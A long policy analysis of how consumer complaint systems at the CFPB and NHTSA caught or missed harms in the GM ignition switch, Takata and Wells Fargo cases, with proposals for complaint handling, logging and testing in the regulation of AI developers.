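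Those disputes are complaints in the ordinary sense, and the case rests on how Equifax handled them, but people sent them to Equifax, not the CFPB. Bloomberg Law's *Equifax to Pay $15 Million Over Flawed Credit Report Probes* (2025) describes a long investigation into issues that Equifax had disclosed from 2022. The CFPB also criticised the bureaus' responses to complaints in 2022, so complaints may have contributed to its interest in Equifax, though the timing doesn't prove it.

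The CFPB sued Experian ten days before it announced the Equifax order, and this case too is mainly about disputes sent to the company. The CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* alleges that Experian routinely forwarded disputes to lenders and adopted their answers, even when it had evidence that a lender was unreliable, and that it put deleted errors back on people's reports. Experian denies this. A judge allowed the case to continue in October 2025, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence in 2026.

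The agency had also approved a similar action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it. ProPublica found that settlement talks ended soon after the change of administration.

Enforcement can also cause complaints. Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, examined large settlements with the student loan company Navient and with Wells Fargo, which had opened accounts without customers' permission. They found that complaints about each company rose around the time of its case, probably because the news told customers that they could complain. The CFPB saw a similar rise in complaints about bank accounts in early 2025, after it announced several enforcement matters. A lawyer who cites complaints to support a case should therefore give their dates, since many may have arrived after the case became public.

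The best evidence that complaints changed the credit bureaus' behaviour comes from a report the CFPB published in 2022. In 2021 all three bureaus had begun to return most complaints without a substantive answer. The CFPB identified the problem from its complaint records and criticised the bureaus' unresponsiveness in the report. It also issued guidance on what it called "shoddy investigation practices". During 2022 all three switched to answering most complaints, and relief rates rose over the next few years, though other pressures may have contributed.

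### Who gets money back

Haendler and Heimer also studied which complaints ended in a payment, using complaints filed between January 2014 and March 2020 and matching each customer's zip code to county census data. About 5% of complaints ended in a payment. The share was 4.21% for the fifth of complaints from the lowest-income areas and 6.26% for the fifth from the highest-income areas. It was 3.95% in the areas with the largest share of African American residents and 5.92% in those with the smallest. Poorer and richer areas filed about the same number of complaints, so the number filed does not explain the income gap.

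The gap hardly existed under the Obama administration. Complaints filed under the first Trump administration were about 30% less likely to end in a payment, and the fall was larger in poorer areas. The fall began around the 2016 election, before the new administration had replaced the CFPB's director. Haendler and Heimer concluded that companies expected a friendlier regulator and became less generous in advance. Haendler and Heimer suggested that banks kept treating richer customers well because those customers bring in more revenue, but they had no direct evidence for this. Their data described counties, so they couldn't tell whether a person complaining from a poor county was poor.

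Haendler and Heimer later obtained the CFPB's confidential data on nearly two million complaints. In their 2025 paper, *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, the average successful complaint brought the customer $1,470. Customers with more income and education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents. The researchers' first study had found no such difference in refund requests. The later finding probably deserves more weight, because the public database had narratives for only 39% of the complaints in the first study.

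The second paper also found that payments rose after the CFPB reviewed a company's replies and sent it a confidential report on what was wrong with them. This is good evidence that checking replies works. But better-off customers gained most, apparently because they had given the company more to act on. A regulator that only pushes companies to answer properly may therefore widen the gap between better-off customers and others.

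*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) found that the identity of the company was one of the strongest predictors of how a complaint would end, while Haendler and Heimer found little evidence that differences between companies drove payments. Both findings can be right because companies receive different kinds of complaints. If a bank gets many complaints about overdraft fees, which often end in refunds, a prediction model will associate the bank with refunds even if the bank treats each complaint just as its competitors do.

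How quickly people get a reply depends somewhat on age and military service. Gruet's *Older Americans and Veterans Wait Longer for Financial Justice* describes a study of 1.27 million complaints from 2014 to 2022. More than 98% of complaints in every group got a response. Servicemembers got timely responses less often than the general population every year, with a gap that peaked at 1.8 percentage points in 2016 and was 0.3 points in 2022. Older people started slightly ahead, but by 2022 they were the least likely of the three groups to get a timely response, and the gap was widest for those in poor areas.

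These differences are small, and they don't account for people who never complained. Mayank Kejriwal, one of the study's researchers, thinks a service to help older people and veterans write better complaints would remove the differences. It could also help with payments, where the gaps are much larger. A better form alone probably wouldn't be enough, since the CFPB's form already asks people what they want the company to do.

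### Replies from a weakened regulator

Russell Vought, a White House official, took control of the CFPB as acting director in February 2025 and ordered it to stop nearly all its work. WTOP reports that a backlog of 16,000 complaints built up. The complaint system had recovered by March 2026, when only about 2,000 of the 6.6 million complaints from 2025 were still waiting for the CFPB to deal with them. The agency has since narrowed its definition of a backlog to complaints that have waited more than 30 days, so later figures will look smaller.

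The rest of the agency's work did not recover in the same way. GAO found that the agency had closed most of its examinations, and it also dropped many of its court cases. American Banker's *CFPB dismisses enforcement action against TransUnion* lists other cases the agency abandoned around the same time, including a suit accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest and one against the Pennsylvania Higher Education Assistance Agency, a student loan servicer. In the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, Vought defended the change as a reversal of his predecessors' "abuses and overreach", which he said had imposed costs on consumers and reduced their choices.

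The three credit bureaus were in different legal positions when this happened, which makes them a rough natural experiment:

| Bureau | Position with the CFPB in 2025 | Complaints closed with relief |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Under a consent order that runs for five years | Mostly kept pace with the number of complaints |
| TransUnion | CFPB dropped one suit and never brought another | Roughly half the earlier rate by October 2025 |
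| Experian | Defending a suit that the CFPB kept | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |

ProPublica, which analysed the complaint data, attributes the falls in relief rates to the weaker CFPB. The bureaus blame a surge in illegitimate complaints, many from credit repair firms that charge people to challenge their debts. TransUnion also said it had begun sending poorly documented third-party complaints to a different internal channel. A surge in illegitimate complaints would lower relief rates, but Equifax faced the same surge without a similar drop, and companies had also become less generous after the 2016 election. ProPublica's explanation is therefore more likely, at least for a good part of the decline.

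A simple explanation is hard to support because Equifax's order covers its handling of disputes without specifically mentioning complaints sent through the CFPB, and Experian's relief rate fell sharply while the agency was suing it. Perhaps a company that has signed an order fears a further violation more than a company in court fears losing. Or the bureaus may have counted relief differently, as the CFPB's statement about closure categories implies.

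The three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Experian gave relief in under 1% of cases, so nearly all of the 2.1 million must have come from the other two. Someone who saw only the national total would miss this and conclude that the bureaus had become more helpful.

Replies have also become slower, though still within the rules. TransUnion took about 40 days on average for several years, and Experian had taken nearly the full 60 days allowed since early 2023. By mid-2025 all three bureaus averaged more than 50 days. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that companies still answer on time but deny relief more often because they realise that the CFPB "has lost its bite". In its comparison for Alabama, the relief rate fell from 49% to 35% in a year, but 92% of complaints there concerned credit reporting, so the drop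 largely reflects how the same three bureaus responded.

Companies' duties to respond have not changed, as Manatt notes, and a forwarded complaint can still get an unresolved problem to someone able to fix it. In comments the CFPB published before the cuts, one New Jersey customer described disputing a debt for over a year with a company that did nothing, then getting a resolution within a week of complaining to the agency. But when a company refuses, the customer now has to seek help elsewhere. State attorneys general and the FTC can bring cases, though the FTC cannot routinely examine companies. Customers can also sue, as Sheppard did, if they can find a lawyer and are able to wait.

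### Whether an AI developer should answer each complainant

A duty to answer would make someone at the company look at the problem, leave a dated record of what the company knew, and give the complainant an account of what happened. It needn't cost much. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in 10,000 complains to the regulator each year. At half an hour per reply, the developer would need about 28 full-time staff. Ten times as many complaints would require 280, which is still affordable for a company of that size.

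Companies will limit the effort they put into complaints unless they have to meet a minimum for each one. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items on people's credit reports. Software did much of the work. If the workers had handled every item themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each. An AI developer would be even more tempted to have a model write its replies, which could be fluent, prompt and complete even if nobody had investigated the complaint.

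Angela Littwin, a law professor, has asked whether the benefits of handling complaints justify the cost, and she returns to that question for the CFPB in *Why Process Complaints* (2016). *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023) summarises her earlier work as concluding that using complaints to regulate is much more cost-effective than resolving them one by one. The case for using complaints to regulate is stronger for AI than for banking. A bank can refund a fee, but a developer cannot take back bad medical advice that someone has already followed, so the most valuable response is often a change that protects the next user.

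A developer should therefore have to respond in full when a complaint alleges serious harm, a significant financial loss, a false statement about a real person, or the loss of an account that someone depends on. If the system gave a wrong answer that did no harm, the developer would only need to acknowledge the complaint, and the regulator could use it as data. If an employer or a bank used the system to make a decision about someone, the employer or bank should respond, because it made the decision and can reverse it. The developer should have to supply the technical information the employer or bank needs, by a deadline that leaves it time to respond.

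The full answer should say which records the company checked, what the system did and whether the company accepts that it failed. It should report separately what the company did for the complainant and what it changed for everyone else. The CFPB's closure categories record only what the company did for the complainant, so a bank that refunds one customer but keeps charging others looks the same as a bank that stops the charge for everyone. The regulator should define both types of action before it starts taking complaints, and it should compare a sample of answers with the developer's logs.

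Some complainants will still get a careful answer that is wrong. In Britain, the independent Financial Ombudsman Service can decide such cases in finance. It can award up to £445,000, according to *Gross Negligence in Bank Payments Law*. It received 305,918 new complaints in 2024/25, about 54% more than the year before, and has missed its own time targets. An AI regulator that offered the same right to everyone who disliked a chatbot's answer would soon have a worse backlog. It could start with people who have lost money, work or a home because of an AI system's decision, in cases where an award or an order to reconsider would remedy some of the harm.

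## Defects and abuses the systems missed

The DOT Office of Inspector General counted 9,266 complaints that NHTSA received between January 2003 and February 2014 about cars that General Motors (GM) later recalled for a faulty ignition switch. Most probably concerned other problems, but several owners described the switch problem exactly. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper used their complaints to explain why the air bags had failed in a fatal crash. ODI had the trooper's report but never investigated the switch. Complaints were much weaker evidence in two other scandals. The air bag maker Takata falsified its test results, and the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that many of its customers did not know they had.

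### One fault, two kinds of complaint

The key in the GM cars turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it from "run" to "accessory", which powers the radio but not the engine. The car then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash. Some owners complained about stalling and others about air bags. Owners whose air bags failed would rarely have known that the key had moved.

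In May 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the car had stalled on a highway. A complaint about a knee against the keys followed in September, and contractors filed it under headlight switches. In 2004 three Ion owners reported that their air bags had not inflated in collisions, one of which happened at 60 miles per hour.

The clearest account came in June 2005, when the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. Her car had shut off three times while she was driving, and a dealer's service manager had reproduced the fault by hitting the keychain with his knee. "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," she wrote. Three more Cobalt owners complained about the ignition before the end of the year, including one whose dealer had taken a key off his chain and advised him to watch where he put his knee.

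GM staff described the same fault in field reports, but GM sent them to ODI under inconsistent codes. It filed one employee's account of stalling a Cobalt with a knee under "Engine and Engine Cooling", and another's account of a Pontiac Solstice under "Electrical". It coded a service bulletin about keys turning by accident as "Steering". An analyst who searched only one of these categories would have missed the other two documents.

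### The trooper's report

In 2006 a Cobalt left the road in Wisconsin and hit some trees, and its air bags did not inflate. The state patrol finished reconstructing the crash in February 2007. The trooper noted that the ignition appeared to have been in the accessory position, then searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts switching off while moving. Three of them mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper concluded that the key had probably turned because it took so little force to move, and that this had stopped the air bags from working.

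GM sent this report to ODI in June 2007, among the documents supporting its early warning entry on the death. GM had coded the entry as involving none of the listed parts. Two ODI employees reviewed the file, but neither recorded the trooper's explanation. One, an air bag investigator, noticed that the car's crash recorder showed the power in accessory mode. He attributed the failure to the long delay between the first impact and the last.

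NHTSA's own crash investigators, who work separately from ODI, raised the same possibility. They told the auditors they had sent ODI their report in April 2007, and ODI said its staff never reviewed it. NHTSA's acting head gave Congress a different account in *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (Friedman, 2014), saying that the final version was not ready until 2008. He said the preliminary version had favoured another explanation, that the tree had given way and softened the impact. But the preliminary version, finished in December 2006, already recorded the position of the switch.

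### A proposal declined and then forgotten

ODI came close to investigating the air bags that same year. An early warning analyst found 43 incidents in which Cobalt air bags might have failed, and referred the problem for further screening in March 2007. Automotive Fleet's *Safety Team to Help NHTSA Improve Defect Probes* reports that NHTSA later reviewed its handling and found that when it asked GM about such crashes, GM gave little information and claimed legal privilege, and NHTSA did not press for more.

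In September a screener formally proposed an investigation of air bags in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. An ODI panel rejected the proposal in November. ODI recorded no reason, but staff later told the auditors that the panel blamed unbelted drivers and cars that had left the road, since air bags may be designed not to deploy in such crashes. The air bag investigator also argued that the two models had about the same complaint rate as similar cars.

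ODI had opened investigations on far less evidence. Ditlow (2014), who ran the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, listed earlier air bag investigations, including one into Jeep Wranglers based on a single complaint and no injuries. Claybrook (2014), a former head of NHTSA, pointed out that the law does not require a trend before the agency investigates. NHTSA's own head of enforcement also disagreed with the panel. He had not attended the meeting, but wrote that with fatal crashes on record this looked like "one we want to jump on".

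The panel asked for someone to keep monitoring the problem. The screener who had written the proposal got the task, but he left NHTSA in 2008 and his division chief never reassigned it.

In April 2009 another Cobalt crashed fatally in Pennsylvania. Its ignition switch was in accessory mode and its air bags did not deploy. Two ODI employees read the crash investigators' findings in February 2010 and told nobody. One said that screening for defects was not his responsibility. The other did not remember the report, but said he would only have looked for problems with engines, power trains and speed control. The division of labour doesn't fully explain why neither of them passed the findings on, because an engine that shuts off is arguably an engine problem.

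That same month, new complaints led a screener to consider reviving the 2007 proposal. The air bag investigator updated his figures and found that the complaint rate had fallen, and the screener dropped the idea. The same investigator appears to have been involved each time. If so, one person's mistaken theory helped defeat the trooper's explanation, the original proposal and the attempt to revive it.

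The warnings continued until the recall. A 2011 analysis of 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems ranked the Cobalt 15th for complaints but fourth for deaths and second for injuries. In 2012 and 2013 GM sent 13 field reports about Cobalt air bags that may have involved the switch. ODI staff read only one of them, mostly because their filter had skipped .docx files. In August 2013 a screener reviewed a complaint from an Ion driver who had fractured an eye socket when the air bags failed, and wrote "no actionable trend indicated". GM announced its first recall for the switch six months later.

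GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries. Only three of the 9,266 complaints to NHTSA had reported a death, so an official who judged the danger from complaints alone would have badly underestimated it.

NHTSA at first blamed GM. Friedman told Congress that the company had withheld critical information, including changes to the part, and that he knew of nothing to suggest the agency had failed in its duty. GM does bear much of the blame. According to a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memo (2014), it had still not told NHTSA about the vast majority of the relevant complaints it had received. But the committee also concluded that NHTSA had enough information to spot a possible defect in 2007 (*Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2014).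 The trooper's report strongly supports that conclusion. By 2015 NHTSA had largely accepted it, admitting that the agency had "discounted or not fully investigated" other people's explanations, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*.

### A normal rate with an abnormal cause

The comparison with similar cars was a poor reason to stop looking into the Cobalt and Ion, even though it sounds like good statistical practice. Friedman told Congress that the two cars were "a little bit above average, but they did not stand out", the Daily Herald reported. His description was probably accurate.

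People in a crash can't easily tell whether their air bags should have opened, so every model attracts some complaints about air bags that worked as designed. A real fault adds a few more, which are easy to lose in the total. These figures are invented, but they show how it happens:

| Air bag complaints per 100,000 cars | Ordinary model | Model with a loose switch |
|---|---|---|
| Air bags correctly stayed shut | 9 | 9 |
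| Various other faults | 1 | 1 |
| Ignition had slipped to accessory | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 13 |

If the maker had sold 200,000 of the cars with the loose switch, ODI would expect 20 complaints and receive 26. Chance alone would produce 26 or more about 11% of the time, so the model would look slightly worse than average, but not alarming. Comparing only crashes that happened with the ignition in the accessory position would be more useful, because this model would have six and ordinary models practically none.

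ODI had the facts to start such a comparison. By November 2007 NHTSA's crash investigators had looked at two fatal Cobalt crashes, in Maryland and Wisconsin, and the recorders in both cars showed accessory mode. ODI could have asked how often that happened in similar cars whose air bags had failed, but it did not because its staff believed that air bags stayed ready to fire for up to 60 seconds after losing power. GM's service literature appeared to confirm this belief, but GM's slides, *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), state that the air bags will not deploy once the ignition has moved out of "run".

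The same slides list 23 allegations of failed front air bags and 26 complaints to NHTSA about the ignition turning off while driving, or about three of each per 100,000 of the 778,563 cars covered. The rusting Mazdas had around 63 reports of failure per 100,000. Any sensible threshold based on rates would have had to flag dozens of lesser problems before it flagged the GM switch.

The fall in the rate by 2010 was equally weak evidence of safety, because owners may complain less about a car as it ages, and the cars still had the same loose switches.

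An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a medical chatbot gives wrong doses about as often as its competitors, but most of its errors come from confusing pounds with kilograms. Its overall error rate would look normal even though the developer could correct most of the errors with a single fix. The regulator should therefore group complaints by what the system was doing when it failed, and test any explanation that a complainant or police officer offers. It should also show each proposal to someone who understands the neighbouring parts of the system. NHTSA adopted versions of both ideas after the GM recall. Its crash investigators now attend the meetings where it decides what to investigate, and ODI looks for links between a symptom in one part of a car and a failure in another.

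### Takata's missing test failures

Takata supplied many carmakers with air bag inflators, some of which could explode in a crash and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. From about 2000, Takata knew that certain inflators had ruptured in testing, and it gave carmakers reports that left out ruptures, according to *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan). Employees, including key executives, discussed the false reports by email, but Takata disciplined nobody for the reports until 2015.

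The carmakers were victims of the fraud too, so requiring them to report what they knew would not have exposed the test failures. Honda, which issued the first recall of Takata inflators in 2008, was also leaving death and injury claims out of its early warning reports. NHTSA received complaints only after inflators had begun to hurt people.

ODI opened an investigation in November 2009 to check whether Honda had recalled enough cars. Takata told ODI that a manufacturing error had affected a limited number of inflators, all sold to Honda. It also disclosed that it had used the same propellant in more than 100 million inflators. ODI accepted the explanation and closed the case in May 2010 without checking whether other carmakers had bought the defective parts (DOT Office of Inspector General, *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight*, 2018).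 NHTSA's lawyers told the Inspector General's auditors that the agency had no reason to doubt Takata until more inflators exploded.

The lawyers are right that no agency can treat every answer as a lie. But Takata had an obvious interest in keeping the recall small, and the 100 million figure showed how much depended on its answers. Independent tests might not have settled the matter. If one inflator in 1,000 ruptured, a test of 50 would have had only about a 5% chance of producing a rupture. Takata's original test records would have been more useful, because an inspector could have compared them with the reports Takata had given carmakers and looked for failures the reports left out.

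In August 2013 ODI received a complaint that an inflator not covered by any recall had exploded, and that the driver had lost the sight of one eye and needed 100 stitches. An ODI employee wrote in October that it might be appropriate to ask Takata how this air bag differed from the others, but recommended "continued surveillance" instead of an investigation. Reuters mentioned the complaint in an article about Takata in January 2014, and an ODI manager returned to it that month, noting the media interest. ODI opened an investigation in June 2014. In its opening summary, ODI wrote that the injuries in the complaints, including this driver's, appeared to be minor.

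So one complaint had gotten through despite a 13-year fraud, and ODI took ten months to investigate. Recalls covered 4.4 million vehicles before the complaint, 12.4 million by October 2014, and 37 million by January 2018. By the summer of 2018, officials had linked the inflators to 15 deaths and more than 220 injuries in the United States. The auditors thought better procedures at ODI would not have prevented the recalls but might have revealed their full extent sooner.

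An AI developer could mislead the companies that build on its model in much the same way, by running a safety test 20 times and sharing only the 17 good results. A regulator should require developers to register each safety test before they run it and keep every result, including those from abandoned runs. Inspectors could then check the results against the register and ask about any that are missing. A developer intent on fraud could still run unregistered tests, but more employees would have to take part, and any of them could report it.

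### Accounts that customers did not know they had

Wells Fargo set demanding sales targets and rewarded staff for selling more products to each customer. Thousands of employees met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not requested. They moved money out of customers' real accounts to make the new ones look active, and invented PINs to activate unrequested debit cards. They also enrolled customers in online banking with email addresses that weren't theirs, so the customers would not have received any messages about it.

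The CFPB's 2016 consent order gives figures from the bank's own analysis of the period from May 2011 to July 2015, and they show why so few customers could have complained:

| Possibly unauthorised | Number | Number that incurred fees | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit accounts | 1,534,280 | About 85,000 (5.5%) | About $2 million |
| Credit card applications | 565,443 | About 14,000 (2.5%) | $403,145 |

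Customers paid no fees on more than 95% of these accounts. Fees on the rest averaged less than $30, and some customers will have paid them without wondering why. Others may have noticed an unfamiliar account and assumed they had forgotten opening it. These explanations fit the rise in complaints that Haendler and Heimer found when the case was in the news.

Each person lost little, so a regulator that ranked cases only by the harm to each complainant would have put this one near the bottom. The case was serious because of the number of people affected and because bank staff had used their names and money without permission. Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties, with $100 million going to the CFPB and the rest to Los Angeles and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks (CFPB, 2016).

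Many Wells Fargo employees complained about abuses that customers could not see. In January 2010, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) asked a senior executive, Carrie Tolstedt, about 700 whistleblower cases of staff gaming the incentive schemes. She replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged people to raise valid complaints, which the bank then investigated. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no sign that the examiners looked for the root cause or asked the bank to analyse the risk.

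OCC examiners received more warnings over the next five years. From early 2010 they were sent the same internal reports as the bank's board, and those reports listed sales abuses as the largest category of calls to the ethics line. The examiners planned a 66-day review of staff pay for 2011, then cut it to a 20-day review of how the bank's auditors covered the subject. In January 2014, after the Los Angeles Times had published two articles about the sales practices, the OCC told the bank it had found nothing in the pay scheme that would encourage aggressive selling. Its examiners had reviewed the scheme only at a "high level" and had not tested any of the allegations. In 2015 the OCC reviewed complaint handling, mainly by meeting with managers, and concluded that oversight was satisfactory.

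The OCC also kept poor records of whistleblower cases. From March 2012 to September 2016, its supervisors received 14 cases about Wells Fargo's sales practices, and eight of them had no documents in the agency's filing system. American Banker's *'Solid reputation'* reports that the Treasury's inspector general later concluded that a proper process for reviewing such cases could have exposed the abuses sooner.

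Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for these practices over the period the CFPB examined. That number was alarming even without customer complaints. A regulator could have called the owners of 100 new accounts chosen at random. If 5% of new accounts were unauthorised, the chance that the sample included none of them would have been under 1%.

### Discrimination that no borrower can see

A Wells Fargo customer could discover an unwanted account by checking, but an applicant who has suffered discrimination from a lender may have no way to find out. This is because applicants see their own refusal or interest rate, but not what the lender offered other people with similar finances.

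Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 62% of equally qualified Black applicants. Of every 100 Black applicants, it refuses 38. It would have refused 30 of them if it had treated both groups alike, so the other eight, about one in five of those refused, lost a loan through discrimination. None of the 38 can tell from their refusal letter whether they are among the eight. Some may complain anyway, but officials investigating each complaint individually would usually find a plausible reason for the refusal.

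The pattern appears only when someone compares the two groups. With about 550 applications from each group, an investigator would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level. A large bank easily receives enough applications for this test, but a small lender with 40 applicants a year does not.

Officials can make that comparison for mortgages because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many US lenders to report applicants' race and the outcome of each application. The groups may differ in income or credit history, so a gap in outcomes doesn't prove discrimination, and examiners still have to read the loan files. Another way to check is to send a lender pairs of testers who differ in race but have matching finances, and compare how it treats them.

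Testing costs much less when software makes the decision. An investigator with access to an AI hiring tool could probably submit 10,000 pairs of applications, differing only in the applicant's name, within a day. But this test would miss a tool that ignores names and marks people down for their postcode or a career break. Investigators therefore also need records of real decisions, with enough information about applicants' sex, race and age to compare the groups. Many employers will not have that information, and some have good legal reasons not to collect it. A rule for AI systems that make such decisions would have to specify who collects the information and keep it away from the people making the decisions.

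### Where each miss arose

These failures arose at different points, and an AI regulator would need a different source of evidence for each:

| Where the miss arose | Vehicle or finance case | AI failure that would fit | Source that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never noticed: the people harmed did not know | Wells Fargo accounts without fees; unequal lending | A hiring tool marks down applicants who took career breaks | Outside test with matched applications |
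| Never reported: someone knew, but did not tell the regulator | Complaints that GM received and did not pass on | A companion chatbot tells users to stop taking medicine, and they are too embarrassed to complain | Access to a sample of the developer's logs |
| Miscoded: the report went under the wrong heading | GM's bulletin on loose keys, filed under steering | An AI agent pays the wrong supplier, and the deployer records a staff error | Audit of incident files against the logs |
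| Not connected: nobody put the pieces together | GM cars that stalled and GM air bags that failed | One model swaps days and months, so a pharmacy misjudges ages and a court service misses deadlines | Logs from several deployers, searchable by model version |
| Declined: officials saw the problem and did not pursue it | ODI's 2007 decision on GM air bags; the OCC's response to 700 whistleblower cases | Officials dismiss a chatbot's dosing errors because competitors have a similar rate | Outside test of the suspected cause |
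| Concealed: the company hid or falsified the evidence | Takata's test reports | A developer leaves failed safety tests out of the results it gives deployers | Insider, followed by an inspection of the original records |

One defect can appear in several rows. Regulators miscoded reports about GM's switch, failed to connect the evidence and declined to investigate, and GM also kept quiet about much of what it knew. Getting any one of several steps right would have been enough to catch the defect, which is partly why the case looks so bad in hindsight. The authorities had fewer chances to catch the problems at Takata and Wells Fargo, but in both cases they received a clear warning and did not follow it up.

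Access to logs is the most attractive of these sources for AI because it covers people who would never complain. But if a chatbot gives life-threatening advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including an example. The regulator would need around 300,000 for a 95% chance, so software would have to do the first reading. Sampling only conversations about medicine or self-harm would be more efficient. Investigators would still have to find out whether anyone had acted on the advice, because the logs would contain only what the chatbot told people.

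Outside tests are better at finding harms that nobody notices, provided the tester thinks of the right question. The tester should normally buy access as an ordinary customer, as NHTSA does when it buys cars from dealers, because a developer that knows who is testing could supply a more careful version of its system. Testers should also take ideas from complaints. One person's unlikely theory about pounds and kilograms may be worth an afternoon of testing even if no one else has mentioned it.

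None of these sources helps much when officials dismiss the evidence. The easiest safeguard is to have someone new review a refusal whenever further evidence arrives, and to require them to answer in writing any specific explanation in the file. ODI had the trooper's explanation on file for more than six years before GM's recall, and a reviewer could have tested it with a parked Cobalt and a bunch of keys.

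## What publication does

The Wisconsin trooper who explained why the Cobalt's air bags failed found much of the evidence on NHTSA's website, where owners had described how their cars switched off. An outsider can no longer read such descriptions in new complaints about a bank without filing a freedom of information request. Since August 2026 the CFPB has published which company a customer complained about and how the company replied, but not what the customer wrote.

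### What each agency makes public

NHTSA posts the text of complaints, without the owner's personal details, alongside the make, model and year of the vehicle. It also posts summaries of its investigations, but it keeps most of the early warning data confidential.

Outsiders therefore see only a small part of the evidence about many defects. In the Jeep seat belt case, they learned the number of complaints to the manufacturer only because ODI investigated and published a summary, and they never learned that number in the Ford tailgate case.

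The CFPB publishes more about how companies treat individual customers, since NHTSA does not ask a carmaker to answer each owner.

| | NHTSA | CFPB since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complainant's own words | Public | Not public for new complaints |
| Company name | Public, with the model and year | Public |
| Company's answer to the complaint | None required | Public as a category, such as "closed with explanation" |
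| Complaints sent straight to the company | Confidential | Confidential if examiners obtain them |
| Investigations | Summaries at opening and closing | Examinations confidential, court cases and orders public |

### How the narratives came and went

The CFPB opened its Consumer Complaint Database in June 2012 with complaints about credit cards. In March 2013 it added mortgages, bank accounts and several kinds of loan, which took the total above 90,000, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Releases Federal Consumer Financial Complaint Data* (2013). Readers could see the company, the product, the type of problem and the company's response. The CFPB's *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Data* (2013) treated publication as discretionary, so a later director could end it without asking Congress.

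In 2014 the agency proposed adding narratives. It received 137 distinct comments and about 30,000 near-identical letters of support. Companies said that unverified stories would damage their reputations. News organisations wanted every narrative published, with or without the customer's consent. The CFPB's *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* (2015) allowed publication only if the customer opted in and staff and software had removed identifying details. The first 7,700 or so narratives appeared in June 2015, as National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Makes Nearly 8,000 Consumer Complaints Public* (2015) reported.

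During the first Trump administration, an acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wanted to close its whole complaint database to the public. In 2019 his successor, Kathleen Kraninger, kept consumers' complaint narratives public and added notices about the limits of the data. A banking association welcomed the notices. *Trump's consumer agency says you shouldn't trust its own complaint database* (2019), a Los Angeles Times column, objected that the agency was casting doubt on its own complaints.

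On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing new narratives, along with the charts and other visualisations on its website. It said that narratives are unverified and one-sided, come from an unrepresentative group of customers, and do not always describe a violation of the law. It also said that publishing them had minimal use and needlessly harmed companies' reputations. It moved the old narratives to an online reading room for records released under the Freedom of Information Act, so researchers can still study them.

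The company's name is still public. According to the CFPB's *How we share complaint data*, each entry also shows:

- the product and the type of problem, both chosen from lists
- the dates when the CFPB received the complaint and sent it to the company
- the customer's state and usually all or part of the ZIP code
- a tag if the customer is 62 or older or has served in the military
- how the customer submitted the complaint
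- the company's response category, whether it was on time, and any public reply
- a complaint number

Anyone can still download these entries in bulk. But an entry about "deposits and withdrawals" at a particular bank looks the same whether the bank held a pay cheque for two days or lost someone's savings.

### Whether the CFPB's reasons hold up

The CFPB is right that nobody checks the allegations. But *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (Pluta, 2026) argues that the company named in each complaint had confirmed that the complainant was a real customer before the CFPB published the narrative, and that Amazon and Google cannot claim the same for their reviews. Erie Meyer, a former CFPB technologist, makes the same point in Protect Borrowers' *Bureau Announces Plans to Suppress Consumer Complaint Information* (2026).

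Pluta's argument is good but slightly overstated. Under the published rules, the CFPB posted a complaint once the company confirmed its relationship with the customer or a deadline passed, so a company could not block publication by staying silent. Confirming that someone has an account also does not confirm what happened to it. AFSA's *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026), a statement from a lenders' trade group, calls a complaint "a claim, not a finding". Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by lawyers for the industry, adds that some politicians and consumer groups treated complaints as if someone had vetted them, and that customers sometimes named the wrong company, though it doesn't say how often.

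Companies are partly responsible for the charge that narratives are one-sided. In 2014 the CFPB offered to let them write a reply beside each narrative. They objected that privacy laws would prevent them from saying anything useful, so the agency gave them an optional list of stock replies, such as "Company believes complaint is the result of an isolated error". Pluta asks why more companies don't use the list. One likely reason is that a stock phrase does little to rebut a detailed accusation.

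The sample is unrepresentative, but so, to at least the same degree, is the data the CFPB still publishes. Few people would mistake one angry customer's story for a survey, but a bank's total of 5,000 complaints looks like a measurement. On its *Consumer Complaint Database* page, the CFPB warns that the complaints are not a statistical sample and tells readers to consider each company's size. Removing the text does not correct the totals, and it takes away details that might show a reader that a complaint was trivial or concerned the wrong company, while leaving the company's name in place.

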